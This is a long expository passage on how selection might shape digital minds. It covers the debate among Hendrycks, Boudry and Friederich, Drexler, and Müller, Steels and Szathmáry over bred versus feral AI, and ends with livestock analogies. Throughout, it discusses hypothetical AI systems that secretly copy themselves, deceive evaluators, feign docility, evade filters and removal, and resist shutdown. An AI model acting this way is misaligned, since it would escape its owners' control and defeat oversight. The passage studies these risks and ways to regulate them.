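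How far the wish can spread this way depends on whom it harms. Suppose a developer makes a version of A that lacks the wish but scores 2.9 for usefulness instead of 3. If the two versions start out equally common and buyers ignore the wish, the original makes up about 97 percent of their combined copies after 100 rounds. But if the wish leads A to use its owner's hardware for unauthorised copies, and this lowers its usefulness to the owner by more than 0.1, the version without the wish eventually becomes more common. A wish that never affects behaviour, or that harms only people other than the buyer, could spread more easily.

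Buyers can also misjudge usefulness. Harris shows that if a system can get more computing power by deceiving human evaluators than its ability alone would bring, selection will favour both ability and deception. The wish to be copied could then spread because minds that have it try harder to impress buyers. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgment.

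### Selection among owners

Owners of digital minds can meet Lewontin's conditions too. They differ in how much of their profit they reinvest, those who reinvest more own more copies later, and a firm may keep the same policy for decades. Suppose two owners each start with 1,000 copies of the same mind, which is indifferent to being copied. Both earn the same rate of profit, but one reinvests all of it and increases its holdings by 20 percent a year, while the other spends half and grows by 10 percent. After 20 years the first owner has about 38,000 copies and the second about 6,700, so the first holds about 85 percent of the total. After 40 years it holds 97 percent.

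Annual growth in the total number of copies rises from 15 percent in the first year to about 18.5 percent after 20 years. The owner is the one who wants more copies, but an observer who saw only these totals might conclude that the minds were evolving a stronger drive to multiply.

Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, modelled how natural selection would shape people's preferences about work, saving and consumption. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximise biological fitness given the available resources, and the population is the largest that the environment can sustain. Nobody has to want a large population for this to happen. Selection favours people who act as if every future generation's welfare mattered as much as their own, and who therefore follow what economists call the golden rule of saving.

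*Natural selection and saving* (Collins, 2013) explains this as the saving rate that gives the highest steady level of consumption across generations. If people save less, later generations have too little equipment, and if they save more, maintaining the equipment uses up output they could have consumed.

Real people do not fit the model very well. Collins notes that saving in developed Western countries is well below the golden rule. *Consumption and fitness* (Collins 2011) identifies two assumptions behind the result: that higher consumption means more descendants, and that savers can protect their property and pass it on. Rich people today spend heavily on things that do not give them more children, but the first assumption fits digital minds better because money can buy copies directly. Whether the second holds depends on the law, since a mind that cannot own property has no savings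 to pass on.

Copying might also favour more patience than sexual reproduction does. In *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) reasoned that sexual reproduction in a stable population should on average favour discounting the future by a factor of two per generation, because a child inherits only half of each parent's genes. Since a copy inherits everything, Hanson expected copying to favour longer time horizons, which fits his prediction that lineages that copy for its own sake will lose out.

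Economists have directly studied whether markets select for people who save. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews several answers. In a model by Nelson and Winter, firms pay for expansion out of their own profits, prices are fixed, and the firms that maximise profits come to dominate. Blume and Easley's own 1992 model of investors favours a trader who saves at the highest rate and divides investments according to the true probabilities of each outcome. If only one trader does both, that trader eventually owns everything.

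But markets do not always favour the most rational owner. Dutta and Radner showed that a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends pays out so much that a run of losses can bankrupt it. If people cannot trade or insure against some outcomes, optimists may bid asset prices so high that better-informed investors spend their money instead of investing it, and so disappear from the market. Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, add that selection for correct beliefs can also fail when consumption grows too quickly, which might well happen in an economy that doubles every year or two. Owners who overestimate what their copies will earn could therefore end up with most of the copies.

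Selection among owners may become stronger once machines can do all work. Trammell and Patel (2025) explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that accumulating capital has so far tended to lower the return on it, because there were not enough workers to use all the equipment. Digital workers would remove that limit. If some people consistently saved more than others, and everyone had equally good investment advice, the savers would own an ever larger share of capital. Trammell and Patel think a highly progressive global tax on capital may be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme, though wars or spendthrift heirs could also interrupt the process.

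Fast-growing owners spread whatever traits their minds have. Suppose that 10 percent of the minds belonging to the owner whose population grows by 20 percent a year want to replicate, compared with 50 percent of the other owner's. Even if neither owner selects for or against this wish, the share of all minds that have it falls from 30 percent to 16 percent in 20 years. If the two owners' percentages are swapped, the share rises to 44 percent. Gardner shows how to split the covariance in Price's equation into a part between groups and a part within them. In this example, all of the change comes from differences between owners.

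Selection within groups can also work against selection between them. Lewontin described a mutation outside the cell nucleus in the mould *Aspergillus*. Inside each fungus, the mutant version crowds out the normal one, but a fungus with only the mutant version dies, so the two persist together. Similarly, minds that secretly copy themselves could spread through a firm's computers while driving the firm towards bankruptcy. They would do better if they could move to another firm before theirs failed.

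Selection could also act on how carefully people choose. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* models AI systems that replicate less because they serve humans. These systems can still have an advantage if systems that share files and infrastructure all fail together, and humans then restore the ones that served them.

Suppose a lineage that puts everything into copying itself triples each year for three years, and then a failure wipes out 95 percent of its copies. It ends with 1.35 times its starting number. A second lineage serves humans and grows more slowly, doubling each year. After the same failure, humans restore enough of its copies to bring it back to half its pre-failure number, which is four times its starting number.

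This advantage disappears if humans often restore the wrong systems, or if the systems can restore themselves. Finding out which systems deserve to be restored also takes effort, and if people who make no effort benefit just as much from the results, natural selection would favour them. Similarly, firms that spend money on more copies might outcompete firms that spend it on testing their digital minds for a hidden wish to replicate.

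### New variation, redesign and changing tastes

In the example with four lineages, average usefulness approaches 3 but can never exceed it, because exact copying only makes existing kinds more or less common. Boudry and Friederich consider reproduction without a source of new variation, as in most computer viruses, a marginal case of natural selection. Copies that keep learning would vary somewhat because their experiences would differ, and their owners could then copy the ones that turned out best. Still, Hanson thought that once the few emulations willing to work for the lowest wages had taken over, their values could evolve only as fast as people's values drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances.

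Developers can also change a trait directly, which would count as transmission in the full Price equation. When A and B have the wish, buyers' choices raise its average from 0.5 to 0.625. If developers then remove it from one in five of the copies that have it, the average returns to 0.5. If they remove it from all of them, the copies no longer differ in this trait, so selection can't change its average.

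For present AI systems, such changes may matter more than selection among copies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes training by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to improve its score, as the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. Developers and users also discard and replace systems based on performance, and this could become more important. But under the definition of selection used with Price's equation, training is mostly transmission, because it changes a model instead of copying one model more than another. Whether trained AI systems wish to replicate could therefore depend mainly on what training puts into them. Removing that wish from a brain emulation would probably be harder, at least until people understood how to edit one.

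AI systems might eventually design their own successors. In Harris's model, humans decide how much computing power each system's descendants get, but not what kind of descendants it designs. A system that performs very well might design poor successors, so average success need not rise over time and could fall to zero. Harris proves that average success will approach the highest reachable level if success has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself, since exact copying preserves improvements. A system with no wish to replicate could also design successors that have one, and buyers' earlier choices would not have prevented this.

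A lineage's usefulness can change. Once most minds are copies of A, their pay falls, which makes other lineages relatively more valuable. Blume and Easley describe a similar problem with firms. Each firm's profitability depends on which others are in the market, so competition may never reach a stable outcome, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. Buyers might also start to avoid minds that want to replicate, perhaps after some expensive incidents, and would then select directly against that wish.

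A lineage of digital minds can also recover after all its copies have stopped running. If an owner has kept D's files and buyers later want what D offers, D could go from no running copies to a majority in a single round.

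## The dispute over whether AI systems are bred or evolve on their own

Lewontin's conditions cover both a farmer breeding the best cows and a weed spreading by itself, but the two processes tend to favour different traits. Since 2023, biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued about which process the AI industry resembles. They disagree about how much control developers and customers have over which systems multiply, and how long that control will last, though none of them thinks that AI systems already multiply freely in the wild.

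### Competition as natural selection

The dispute began with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between countries may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

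Hendrycks thinks AI systems will easily meet Lewontin's conditions, even without exact copying, because a firm that trains a new system from scratch still reuses designs and data that worked before.

Hendrycks then imagines companies giving their AI agents different rules. One company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent can do everything the first one can, plus a few profitable things it can't. Other firms adopt similar agents or lose business. People stop checking the agents' work after months without a mistake. Agents may also become harder to switch off, since a firm with two systems is more likely to discard the one its daily operations don't depend on.

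Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system's own information spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. An AI system that automates a job and leaves the worker unemployed can count as selfish. A system could therefore be selfish even if it had no preferences and spread only because millions of customers wanted it. This broad definition makes the conclusion easier to accept, but it means that selection for selfishness need not produce a wish to replicate.

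An agent can be selfish in this sense without preserving itself or hoarding power. Hendrycks notes that it might spread further by giving up some of its resources to create other agents, and by making them slightly different from itself so that no single weakness could destroy them all.

One could object that people do the choosing, just as dog breeders do. Hendrycks replies that people who nominally control AI often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive, so "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". Competition does limit managers' choices, but the direction it pushes them in depends on what customers and courts reward. In Hendrycks's example, the lawbreaking agent does better only if it usually goes unpunished or if the fines are smaller than the profits.

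### Who controls reproduction

Boudry and Friederich wrote *The Selfish Machine* largely in response to Hendrycks. They agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. But they object that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses which variants reproduce.

They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces" to show how much the broad definition leaves out. A Darwinian space places evolving populations along several dimensions by how closely they resemble the textbook case. The dimensions include how accurately traits pass to offspring, whether small changes in design cause small changes in success, and whether success depends on an individual's own qualities or on luck. Empires are a marginal case, because some grow at the expense of others but they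 don't clearly have offspring.

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems also differ from the textbook case of natural selection. Developers borrow ideas from competitors, so lineages become tangled instead of branching like a family tree. New versions can be large, planned redesigns. Above all, intelligent people decide which versions to keep. Borrowing and redesign weaken the analogy with wild animals, but we can't predict from them which traits will spread. Who does the selecting matters more, because that determines what a version must be good at to survive.

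They suggest that domesticated species are a better comparison. A population is domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and it goes feral if it escapes that control. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems have so far been fully domesticated, because people decided which ones to develop, approve and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself and competing with other models.

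Breeders can select for the opposite of what blind selection would favour. They made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, partly by killing dogs that attacked people or refusing to breed from them. Other breeders selected for aggression to produce fighting dogs. Similarly, an army that kept only its deadliest AI weapons would be domesticating them, as long as it controlled their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe.

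They also consider whether market competition could produce selfish AI systems that nobody intended to make. In response, they point to aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer despite competition. Airlines advertise their safety records, and the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

But airline passengers have a strong reason to care about safety, since they are on the plane when it crashes. A firm that buys an AI agent may suffer nothing when the agent harms someone else. In that case, only regulators, courts or public opinion can make the harm affect sales. Boudry and Friederich allow for this, since they expect competition to be safe only where consumer preferences, regulation or liability reward safety. They also concede that AI can go wrong in more ways than a nuclear reactor because it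 has far more uses, and that engineers understand less well how it works.

Deception is a harder problem for the comparison with breeding, because an AI system that understood how people were selecting it could pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system would do this, but they point out that the argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For evolution to be the cause of that selfishness, the trait would have to build up over many generations without developers managing to stop it.

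This is a good reply to the claim that selection alone will make AI systems selfish, but it is less reassuring for an owner. A wish to replicate could enter a lineage through training or luck, and deception could then protect it. Boudry and Friederich do not deny this, but they set such cases aside because the process would not be Darwinian.

Boudry and Friederich do accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's argument. They would expect AI systems to develop animal-like drives to survive and dominate if the systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations. Even then, intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. This could change which traits spread, but either way their former owners would have lost control of how many copies exist.

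### Selected to please

The engineer Eric Drexler makes a similar case in AI Prospects' *The Resource Frame*, which he substantially revised in January 2026. Drexler suggests that people expect intelligent systems to protect themselves because all the intelligent creatures they know descend from ancestors that had to. AI training instead keeps the parameters that reduce errors on a task, and researchers keep the designs and data that produce useful systems. None of these steps rewards a system for its own survival.

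It may be unclear what an AI system would preserve. A single AI product might use dozens of models for brief tasks, and many instances might learn from each other's experience through shared updates. Knowledge would then persist without any individual having to survive.

Drexler, like Boudry and Friederich, compares AI systems with domestic animals, but he worries more than they do about what happens when selection succeeds. Systems that people select for being pleasing could become so pleasing that they damage people's judgment and independence. Social media algorithms already do some of this by giving users what keeps them engaged, even when it leads to addiction and polarisation. An AI companion that made its users miserable whenever they logged off might sell very well, and its developer would then run more copies of it even if the companion had no wish to be copied.

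The market for finished systems rewards survival, although training does not. Firms keep running systems that customers keep paying for, and customers might keep paying because a system is useful, because it flatters them, or because replacing it would be too disruptive. Drexler and Hendrycks predict many of the same traits in systems selected this way, but Drexler describes the traits as a result of pleasing people, while Hendrycks describes them as a form of selfishness.

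Imitation could also give language models a wish to replicate. They learn from text by and about people who want to stay alive and gain power, and they can reproduce the patterns in that text. Drexler thinks a learned pattern like this depends on context and is easier to change than a drive that organises everything an animal does.

Drexler argues that people who see AI as inherently dangerous have the harder case to prove, because they must show that every sufficiently capable AI system will become a dangerous agent, while he only has to show that some designs stay controllable. This argument works against the claim that danger is inevitable, but not against Hendrycks, who expects some developers to build safe systems and lose to competitors who don't.

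### Copies as a means to other goals

Omohundro's argument about self-preservation is one case of what philosophers and AI researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals might all try to survive, gather resources and gain power, and perhaps make copies of themselves. Boudry's Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's short version, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead."

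How many copies such a system would want depends on its goal. Suppose a system has one task and a 10 percent chance of breaking down before it finishes. If breakdowns are independent, one spare copy cuts the chance of failure by 9 percentage points, to 1 percent, and a second cuts it by only 0.9 points, to 0.1 percent. Each further spare helps less, so before long another isn't worth its running cost.

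A system that wanted to make as much money as possible would never finish its task, but it would not copy itself without limit. In the earlier example of the lawyer, it would stop at 2,500 copies, the same number the monopoly owner would choose. When a mind copies itself only to make money, the number of copies doesn't necessarily change if the mind decides instead of its owner.

Drexler does not dispute the logic of instrumental convergence, but points out that it applies only to systems that act on final goals, which are goals pursued for their own sake. A model can explain why survival is useful without doing anything to survive, and a system can be very intelligent without having long-term goals of its own.

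Boudry adds in *What Does AI Want?* that the word "goal" means different things for animals and digital systems. An animal's drives persist in every situation and are tied to a sense of self, while a digital system has narrow, programmed targets and does nothing unless asked. *Instrumental succession* likewise calls it an anthropomorphic bias to expect engineered AI systems to behave like evolved organisms.

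Drexler is right that the argument needs this condition, but buyers can satisfy it by giving an AI agent a goal and leaving it to work. One reader replied to Boudry that such agents already pursue goals for longer and longer periods. Drexler notes that some kinds of training, design choices or the pursuit of profit could make AI systems act on goals or protect themselves. He considers these risks avoidable, whereas a drive that came with intelligence itself would not be. Owner demand could therefore create minds that copy themselves, though only while they pursue a goal that copies would help them reach.

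Hendrycks relies instead on "fitness convergence", the idea that traits that help systems spread will become common, whatever the systems want. He doubts that a fanatical system, such as one obsessed with making paperclips, would do well against competitors without the obsession. The same reasoning should apply to a system obsessed with copying itself, which fits Hanson's prediction that minds that copy indiscriminately will lose out in the long run.

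### Breeders and ecosystems

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels joined the dispute in April 2026 with a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In their abstract, which the Living Library reprints in *Evolvable AI*, they warn that AI systems able to undergo Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. In what they call breeder scenarios, humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In ecosystem scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs such as the digital organisms of Tierra.

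A replicator does not have to be intelligent to be dangerous. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects. AI systems also need some of the same resources as people, so a system that replicated efficiently enough would eventually take resources that people need.

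The paper's claims about the present are more cautious. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the authors acknowledge that humans still maintain AI systems and that experiments in open-ended self-improvement remain in closed test environments. They also think breeder scenarios are less likely to end in catastrophe than ecosystem scenarios.

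This division between breeder and ecosystem closely matches Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral systems. But Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with domestication is too reassuring, partly because it presumes central control. Anyone can easily copy and modify an open-weight model, so many users, hobbyists and competitors affect which versions spread. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their conclusion that this process "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

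Boudry replies that selection isn't blind just because many people do the selecting. Thousands of people bred the crop varieties and dogs of the Middle Ages, often without any plan. Dogs became more varied because these people wanted different things. AI systems with many different users should likewise be less likely to converge on a single selfish type.

This is a good argument about what most AI systems will be like, but a much weaker one about the worst of them. Although variety among breeders makes it unlikely that every lineage will go feral, the chance that at least one will rises with the number of breeders. Suppose 10,000 people each modify a model, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing a version that can spread by itself. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 63 percent.

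Müller and his co-authors also object that selection continues after a developer releases a system. Even if the developer selects for docility, platforms may favour versions that keep users engaged, and criminals may favour versions that attack computers or evade filters. This later selection could bring back traits that the developer had removed.

Boudry accepts that this could happen but considers it breeding by people with bad intentions. Tobacco companies design addictive cigarettes, and the harm can be explained without blind evolution. This fits the definition of domestication as control of reproduction. But someone who selects AI systems for evading filters is also selecting a skill that would help the systems escape. The criminals might control reproduction at first, then lose control because of the trait they bred for.

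The two sides disagree even about ordinary breeding. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for a stronger drug and sugar beet for more sugar. Boudry thinks this is a misleading way to describe people getting what they want, like claiming that a poodle's genes manipulate us with fluffy fur. One way to decide is to ask what would happen if people changed their minds. If they stopped liking fluffy dogs, breeders would produce fewer poodles. Addiction is a less clear case, because someone may want to stop buying a product but be unable to.

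### Breeding for intelligence

Another objection from Müller and his co-authors does not depend on who the breeders are. In the past, people bred animals and plants for traits such as milk yield or fur colour, which did not affect the breeders' ability to control reproduction. Müller and his co-authors fear that breeding AI systems for intelligence, as developers do, will narrow the intelligence gap that makes human control possible. The NESS (2026), a science blog that discussed the paper, notes that humans have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves.

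Boudry points to chess programs, which developers have spent decades making stronger. They now easily beat every human player but are no harder to control. A desire to dominate does not come with greater ability. Boudry thinks somebody would have to program that desire, or blind selection would have to produce it over thousands of generations.

Escaping control requires both a reason to escape and the ability. Chess programs show that greater skill doesn't necessarily create a reason. They provide little evidence about ability, because they can only choose moves, however well they play. Systems that can write software, persuade people and rent computers could be able to escape. Selecting for those skills would not by itself create a wish to replicate, but it would make that wish matter more in any mind that had it for some other reason.

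The institute's summary adds that imperfect attempts to control reproduction will favour whatever can evade them, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a million unauthorised copies of an AI system are running, and 100 of them are resistant to removal. Each security sweep deletes 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only half of the resistant ones, and the survivors multiply a hundredfold between sweeps. Resistant copies make up 0.5 percent of the population after the first sweep, 20 percent after the second and 93 percent after the third.

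This result depends on the survivors being able to multiply. If only the owner can make copies, and always makes them from a clean original, resistant copies leave no descendants, even if some avoid deletion for a while. The comparison with antibiotics therefore works better as an argument against letting AI systems go feral than as evidence that they are about to.

Boudry agrees that feral AI systems would be hard to eliminate, and he thinks it plausible that some will get loose through accident or malice. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which people use docile AI systems to hunt feral ones. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, though Boudry acknowledges that humans drove some large animals to extinction. Even a stalemate would leave a lasting population of digital minds, or at least of replicating programs, that no buyer asked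 for.

### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry condensed these replies into a PNAS commentary arguing that the April paper overstated how close the danger was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*. They began with the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious or irreversible damage. They want regulators to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible, because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse.

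Boudry objected in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution can also kill people. His example was opposition to nuclear power, which led people to burn more coal and other fossil fuels, causing deaths from air pollution. He allowed that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment. This part of the exchange is about what governments should do when experts disagree, and it does not show whether control of AI reproduction will fail.

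The paper's more specific argument is that breeding could go wrong even while humans are in control. As AI systems become more complex, developers won't understand how the systems work inside and will have to judge them by their behaviour. Behavioural tests can easily miss rare disasters. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, 10,000 tests have only about a 1 percent chance of revealing the problem. A million copies that each do 100 tasks a day would fail this way about 100 times a day.

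Boudry answers that breeders have always worked this way: for thousands of years they selected dogs by how they looked and behaved, without knowing anything about genetics. But breeders could usually watch a new kind of dog for years before it became common, whereas an owner could make a million copies of a new AI system at once, and all of them would share any hidden fault.

Müller and colleagues also see a trade-off between how useful a system is and how easy it is to control. An assistant that asks for permission before every step is safer but slower, and customers in a hurry may prefer one that doesn't ask. By choosing it, buyers would help cause a loss of control that none of them wanted.

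The authors argue that deception would give AI systems leverage over people whether it came from evolution or from training. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry had attributed apparent deception mostly to language models continuing stories as a human author might. He also argued that developers respond to bad behaviour by retraining their models, so deception should make a lineage less successful. In *What Does AI Want?*, his response to the authors, he adds that a language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds.

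This goes too far because, in Harris's model, systems can spread by deceiving their evaluators. Retraining can remove deception that developers notice, but undetected deception remains.

The sides disagree most directly about timing. In April, according to The Brighter Side of News, the authors accepted that no known AI agent could fully replicate itself, but by July they were citing tests in which AI systems had copied themselves without permission. They accept that evolution did not cause this behaviour, but think the copying could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. For that to happen, the copies would also have to stay running, pass on their differences and make further copies.

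Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter that PNAS published on 10 July, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody turns it into measurements. They propose checking each AI system for five things:

- whether it can create new instances of itself;
- whether its memories, instructions or code persist from one version to the next;
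- whether anything changes them, such as further training or self-modification;
- whether some versions do better than others, for example in tests or sales;
- whether it can act on its surroundings through browsers, cloud computers or robots.

Many ordinary AI products would already meet most of these conditions. A commercial assistant that remembers its users, receives regular updates, competes for customers and can browse the web lacks only the ability to copy itself. The first check is therefore the most useful for telling breeding from uncontrolled evolution, though the others would help show how quickly a population could change once copying was out of control.

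Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of changes to their instructions, memories, tools and training. Before releasing such an agent, a developer would have to ensure that it could not acquire cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision. Most of these thresholds are prohibitions rather than numerical limits, so regulators would still have to decide what counts as supervision. Even so, checking whether a developer had met them would be easier than checking whether a system is selfish.

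### Who can stop a lineage

Everyone in this dispute thinks uncontrolled replication would be dangerous and that control of reproduction is decisive. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and the April paper calls for complete, central human control of reproduction. Hendrycks, who sees little point in distinguishing artificial from natural selection, still advises against giving AI systems rights for several decades, because rights would limit people's influence over which systems spread.

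Researchers have not settled how secure that control is. Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral at some point, so he differs from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry mainly over how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. Their estimates rest largely on analogies with viruses, pests, dogs and crops. No one has observed a population of AI systems escaping and evolving outside a test.

The two sides also disagree about whether market selection counts as breeding, partly because controlling a particular copy is different from controlling its lineage. Someone may be able to stop the copy without being able to stop the lineage.

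| Arrangement | Who can stop one copy | Who can stop the whole lineage |
|---|---|---|
| One developer keeps the files | The developer | The developer |
| Anyone can download the files | Whoever is running the copy | Nobody, unless everyone with the files agrees |
| Copies buy or steal their own computing power | Whoever can find the copy and cut it off | Possibly nobody |

Boudry is right that people are still breeding a model when anyone can download it, although no single breeder controls the lineage, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry rightly point out. Each copy runs because somebody wants it to, so demand sets the number of copies as long as they depend on people to run them. If everyone lost interest, the copies would stop running even if they wanted to continue, unless they could obtain their own computing power.

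## Domesticated animals and crops: what owners' control did to numbers and traits

People have controlled the reproduction of some animals and plants for around ten thousand years. Farm animals still have urges to mate, nest and raise young, but their owners usually decide which animals breed and how many offspring grow up. If owner demand sets the size of such a population, it should rise and fall with what people buy, even while the animals' urges stay the same.

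### Numbers follow the market in both directions

Livestock numbers closely track demand, according to Rural 21's *A sector in transition* (2024). Chickens are the clearest case. World poultry meat output rose from 7.5 million tonnes in 1961 to 128.3 million in 2022, according to UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) figures in the Irish Farmers Journal's *Growth of chicken and pork as the meats of choice*. In *Global Poultry Feed Protein Sources*, Qadeer (2026) added up the FAO's country figures and got 14.8 billion living chickens in 2000 and 32.2 billion in 2024. The 2024 total is probably too high. Other tallies of FAO data give about 27 billion for 2023, and the gap is close to the size of China's flock, which Qadeer may have counted twice. Even the lower figure means the number of chickens has grown by about 80 percent since 2000.

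The world had nearly 1.6 billion cattle in 2024, 8.7 percent more than in 2015, according to FAO estimates reported in Leatherbiz's *EU reports fall in cattle herd as global figures grow* (2026). Over the same years, the European Union's herd fell from 79.7 million to 71.9 million. Europeans have been eating less beef, and nothing suggests that the cattle's own drive to breed weakened.

More productive animals can also mean fewer animals. Rural 21 reports that the United States produces 60 percent more milk than in the 1940s with 80 percent fewer cows. The 80 percent seems to be the fall in cows per litre, since the herd shrank from about 25 million to under 10 million, but either way each cow gives several times as much milk. In the earlier lawyer example, doubling each copy's productivity quadrupled the number of copies because clients bought far more legal work once it became cheaper.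 Demand for milk in the United States did not grow that much. Whether more capable digital minds become more numerous will also depend on how much more of their work people want as its price falls.

The sharpest fall in numbers came when machines replaced an animal. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors, trucks and cars took over their work. Numbers fell because farmers stopped arranging matings and sold many of the surplus animals for slaughter, not because the animals had lost the urge to mate. Horse numbers later recovered to several million because people wanted them for riding and racing.

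Mules are crosses between horses and donkeys and are almost always sterile, so no line of mules can inherit a stronger drive to multiply. Yet the United States had nearly 6 million of them in the mid-1920s, and their numbers fell along with those of horses when demand for draught animals collapsed. A population can therefore grow large and shrink again without its members reproducing.

Unlike owned horses, feral horses on public land in the American West can multiply whether or not anyone wants to buy one. Herds can grow by up to 20 percent a year if nobody removes animals, and at that rate they double in about four years. There are roughly 70,000 feral horses and burros there, nearly three times as many as the government thinks the land can support. The same species thus supports both accounts of population growth, depending on whether an owner controls breeding and pays for the feed.

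Owners also need permission to farm a species. When China banned the eating of land-based wild animals in 2020, it counted species as wild if they were not on its official list of livestock. Bamboo rats, civets and porcupines were not on the list, so farmers could no longer raise them for food, even though these industries were already established (Javanaud and Poore, 2026, *Defining a Farmed Animal*).

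### Hens that stopped sitting

A broody hen sits on her eggs, defends the nest and stops laying for weeks. For most of history, farmers depended on this behaviour, since a hen that wouldn't sit would hatch no chicks. Egyptians and then Chinese perfected large-scale artificial incubation at least 3,000 years ago. Once eggs could be hatched without a hen, the main effect of broodiness was that farmers got fewer eggs.

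Some breeds have lost it almost completely, while others have kept it. *The GTPase Activating Rap/RanGAP Domain-Like 1 Gene*, a genetic study of chicken reproduction, compares the chicken's wild ancestor with four domestic breeds.

| Breed | Share of hens that go broody | Eggs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Red junglefowl (wild ancestor) | 100% | 60–130 |
| Xinghua | 70–80% | 60–130 |
| Ningdu Sanhuang | 50–60% | 60–130 |
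| Baier Huang | 10–15% | 180 |
| Leghorn | None | Up to about 300 |

The Leghorn's egg count comes from *Genetic loci inherited from hens lacking maternal behaviour* (Basheer, Haley and colleagues, 2015), which gives 300 eggs a year for modern laying strains and only 10 to 15 for wild junglefowl. The researchers crossed White Leghorns with Silkies, an ornamental breed prized for its mothering, to test whether the difference in broodiness was genetic. They kept hens in pens with nest boxes and hard-boiled eggs, and counted a hen as broody if she stayed on the nest, raised her feathers and clucked for two days running. None of the Leghorns became broody, compared with 90.5 percent of the Silkies and 97 percent of the first-generation crosses. When the crosses bred with each other, 46 percent of their daughters became fully broody, 28 percent partly so and 26 percent not at all.

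Since every hen lived in similar conditions, genes must explain most of the gap between the breeds, though no single gene does. The Silkie version of a region on chromosome 1 accounts for about 26 percent of the difference, and one on chromosome 8 for about 12 percent of the difference in how early hens start to sit. In several other regions, the Leghorn version appeared to make hens more broody. Basheer and colleagues suspect that these regions increase laying. A hen has to lay before she can sit, so one that lays for longer has more chances to become broody.

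If so, the trait buyers wanted also increased a reproductive behaviour they didn't want, much as initiative might make a digital mind both more useful and more likely to copy itself. Breeders still managed to get rid of broodiness, because other genes affected it separately from laying and because broody hens are easy to spot.

Breeders of Leghorns therefore did select against the behaviour, and incubators made this possible. Without incubators, a gene for not sitting would be "effectively lethal", as Basheer and colleagues put it. It is less certain when the selection happened. The strongest sign of past selection in the chicken genome is in a region of chromosome 5 that also affects broodiness, and ancient DNA suggests that this selection may be only about 500 years old, around the time incubators spread in Renaissance Europe. But Silkies and Leghorns do not differ at the mutation researchers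 had singled out in that region, so that mutation can't explain why Silkies sit and Leghorns don't.

Broodiness survived where buyers' demand for eggs was weaker. The Changshun, a Chinese breed that farmers keep for its green-shelled eggs, is still strongly broody, and *Ovarian Transcriptome Profile from Egg-Laying Period to Incubation Period* presents its results partly as a way to help breeders who want to reduce this trait.

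A behaviour can disappear much faster when breeders select against it than when they just stop needing it. In an invented example, suppose 1 percent of hens never sit, daughters take after their mothers, and non-sitters leave 25 percent more daughters because they lay more eggs. Non-sitters become the majority in 21 generations. Now suppose breeders don't care whether hens sit, and the only change is a mutation that removes broodiness from one hen in 10,000 each generation. After 21 generations, only about 1.2 percent of hens are non-sitters.

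Exact copying would prevent even that slow decay, so a digital mind's wish to replicate would not fade just because owners had no use for it.

### Turkeys and bananas

Breeders selected commercial turkeys for breast meat, and modern toms are so heavy and broad that they can no longer mate reliably. Farms that produce breeding stock now depend on artificial insemination. The birds still have the urge to breed. Toms display to hens, and hens go broody often enough that farmers have to manage it. Mating ability declined as a by-product of selection for meat, and the decline cost breeders little because they could use artificial insemination.

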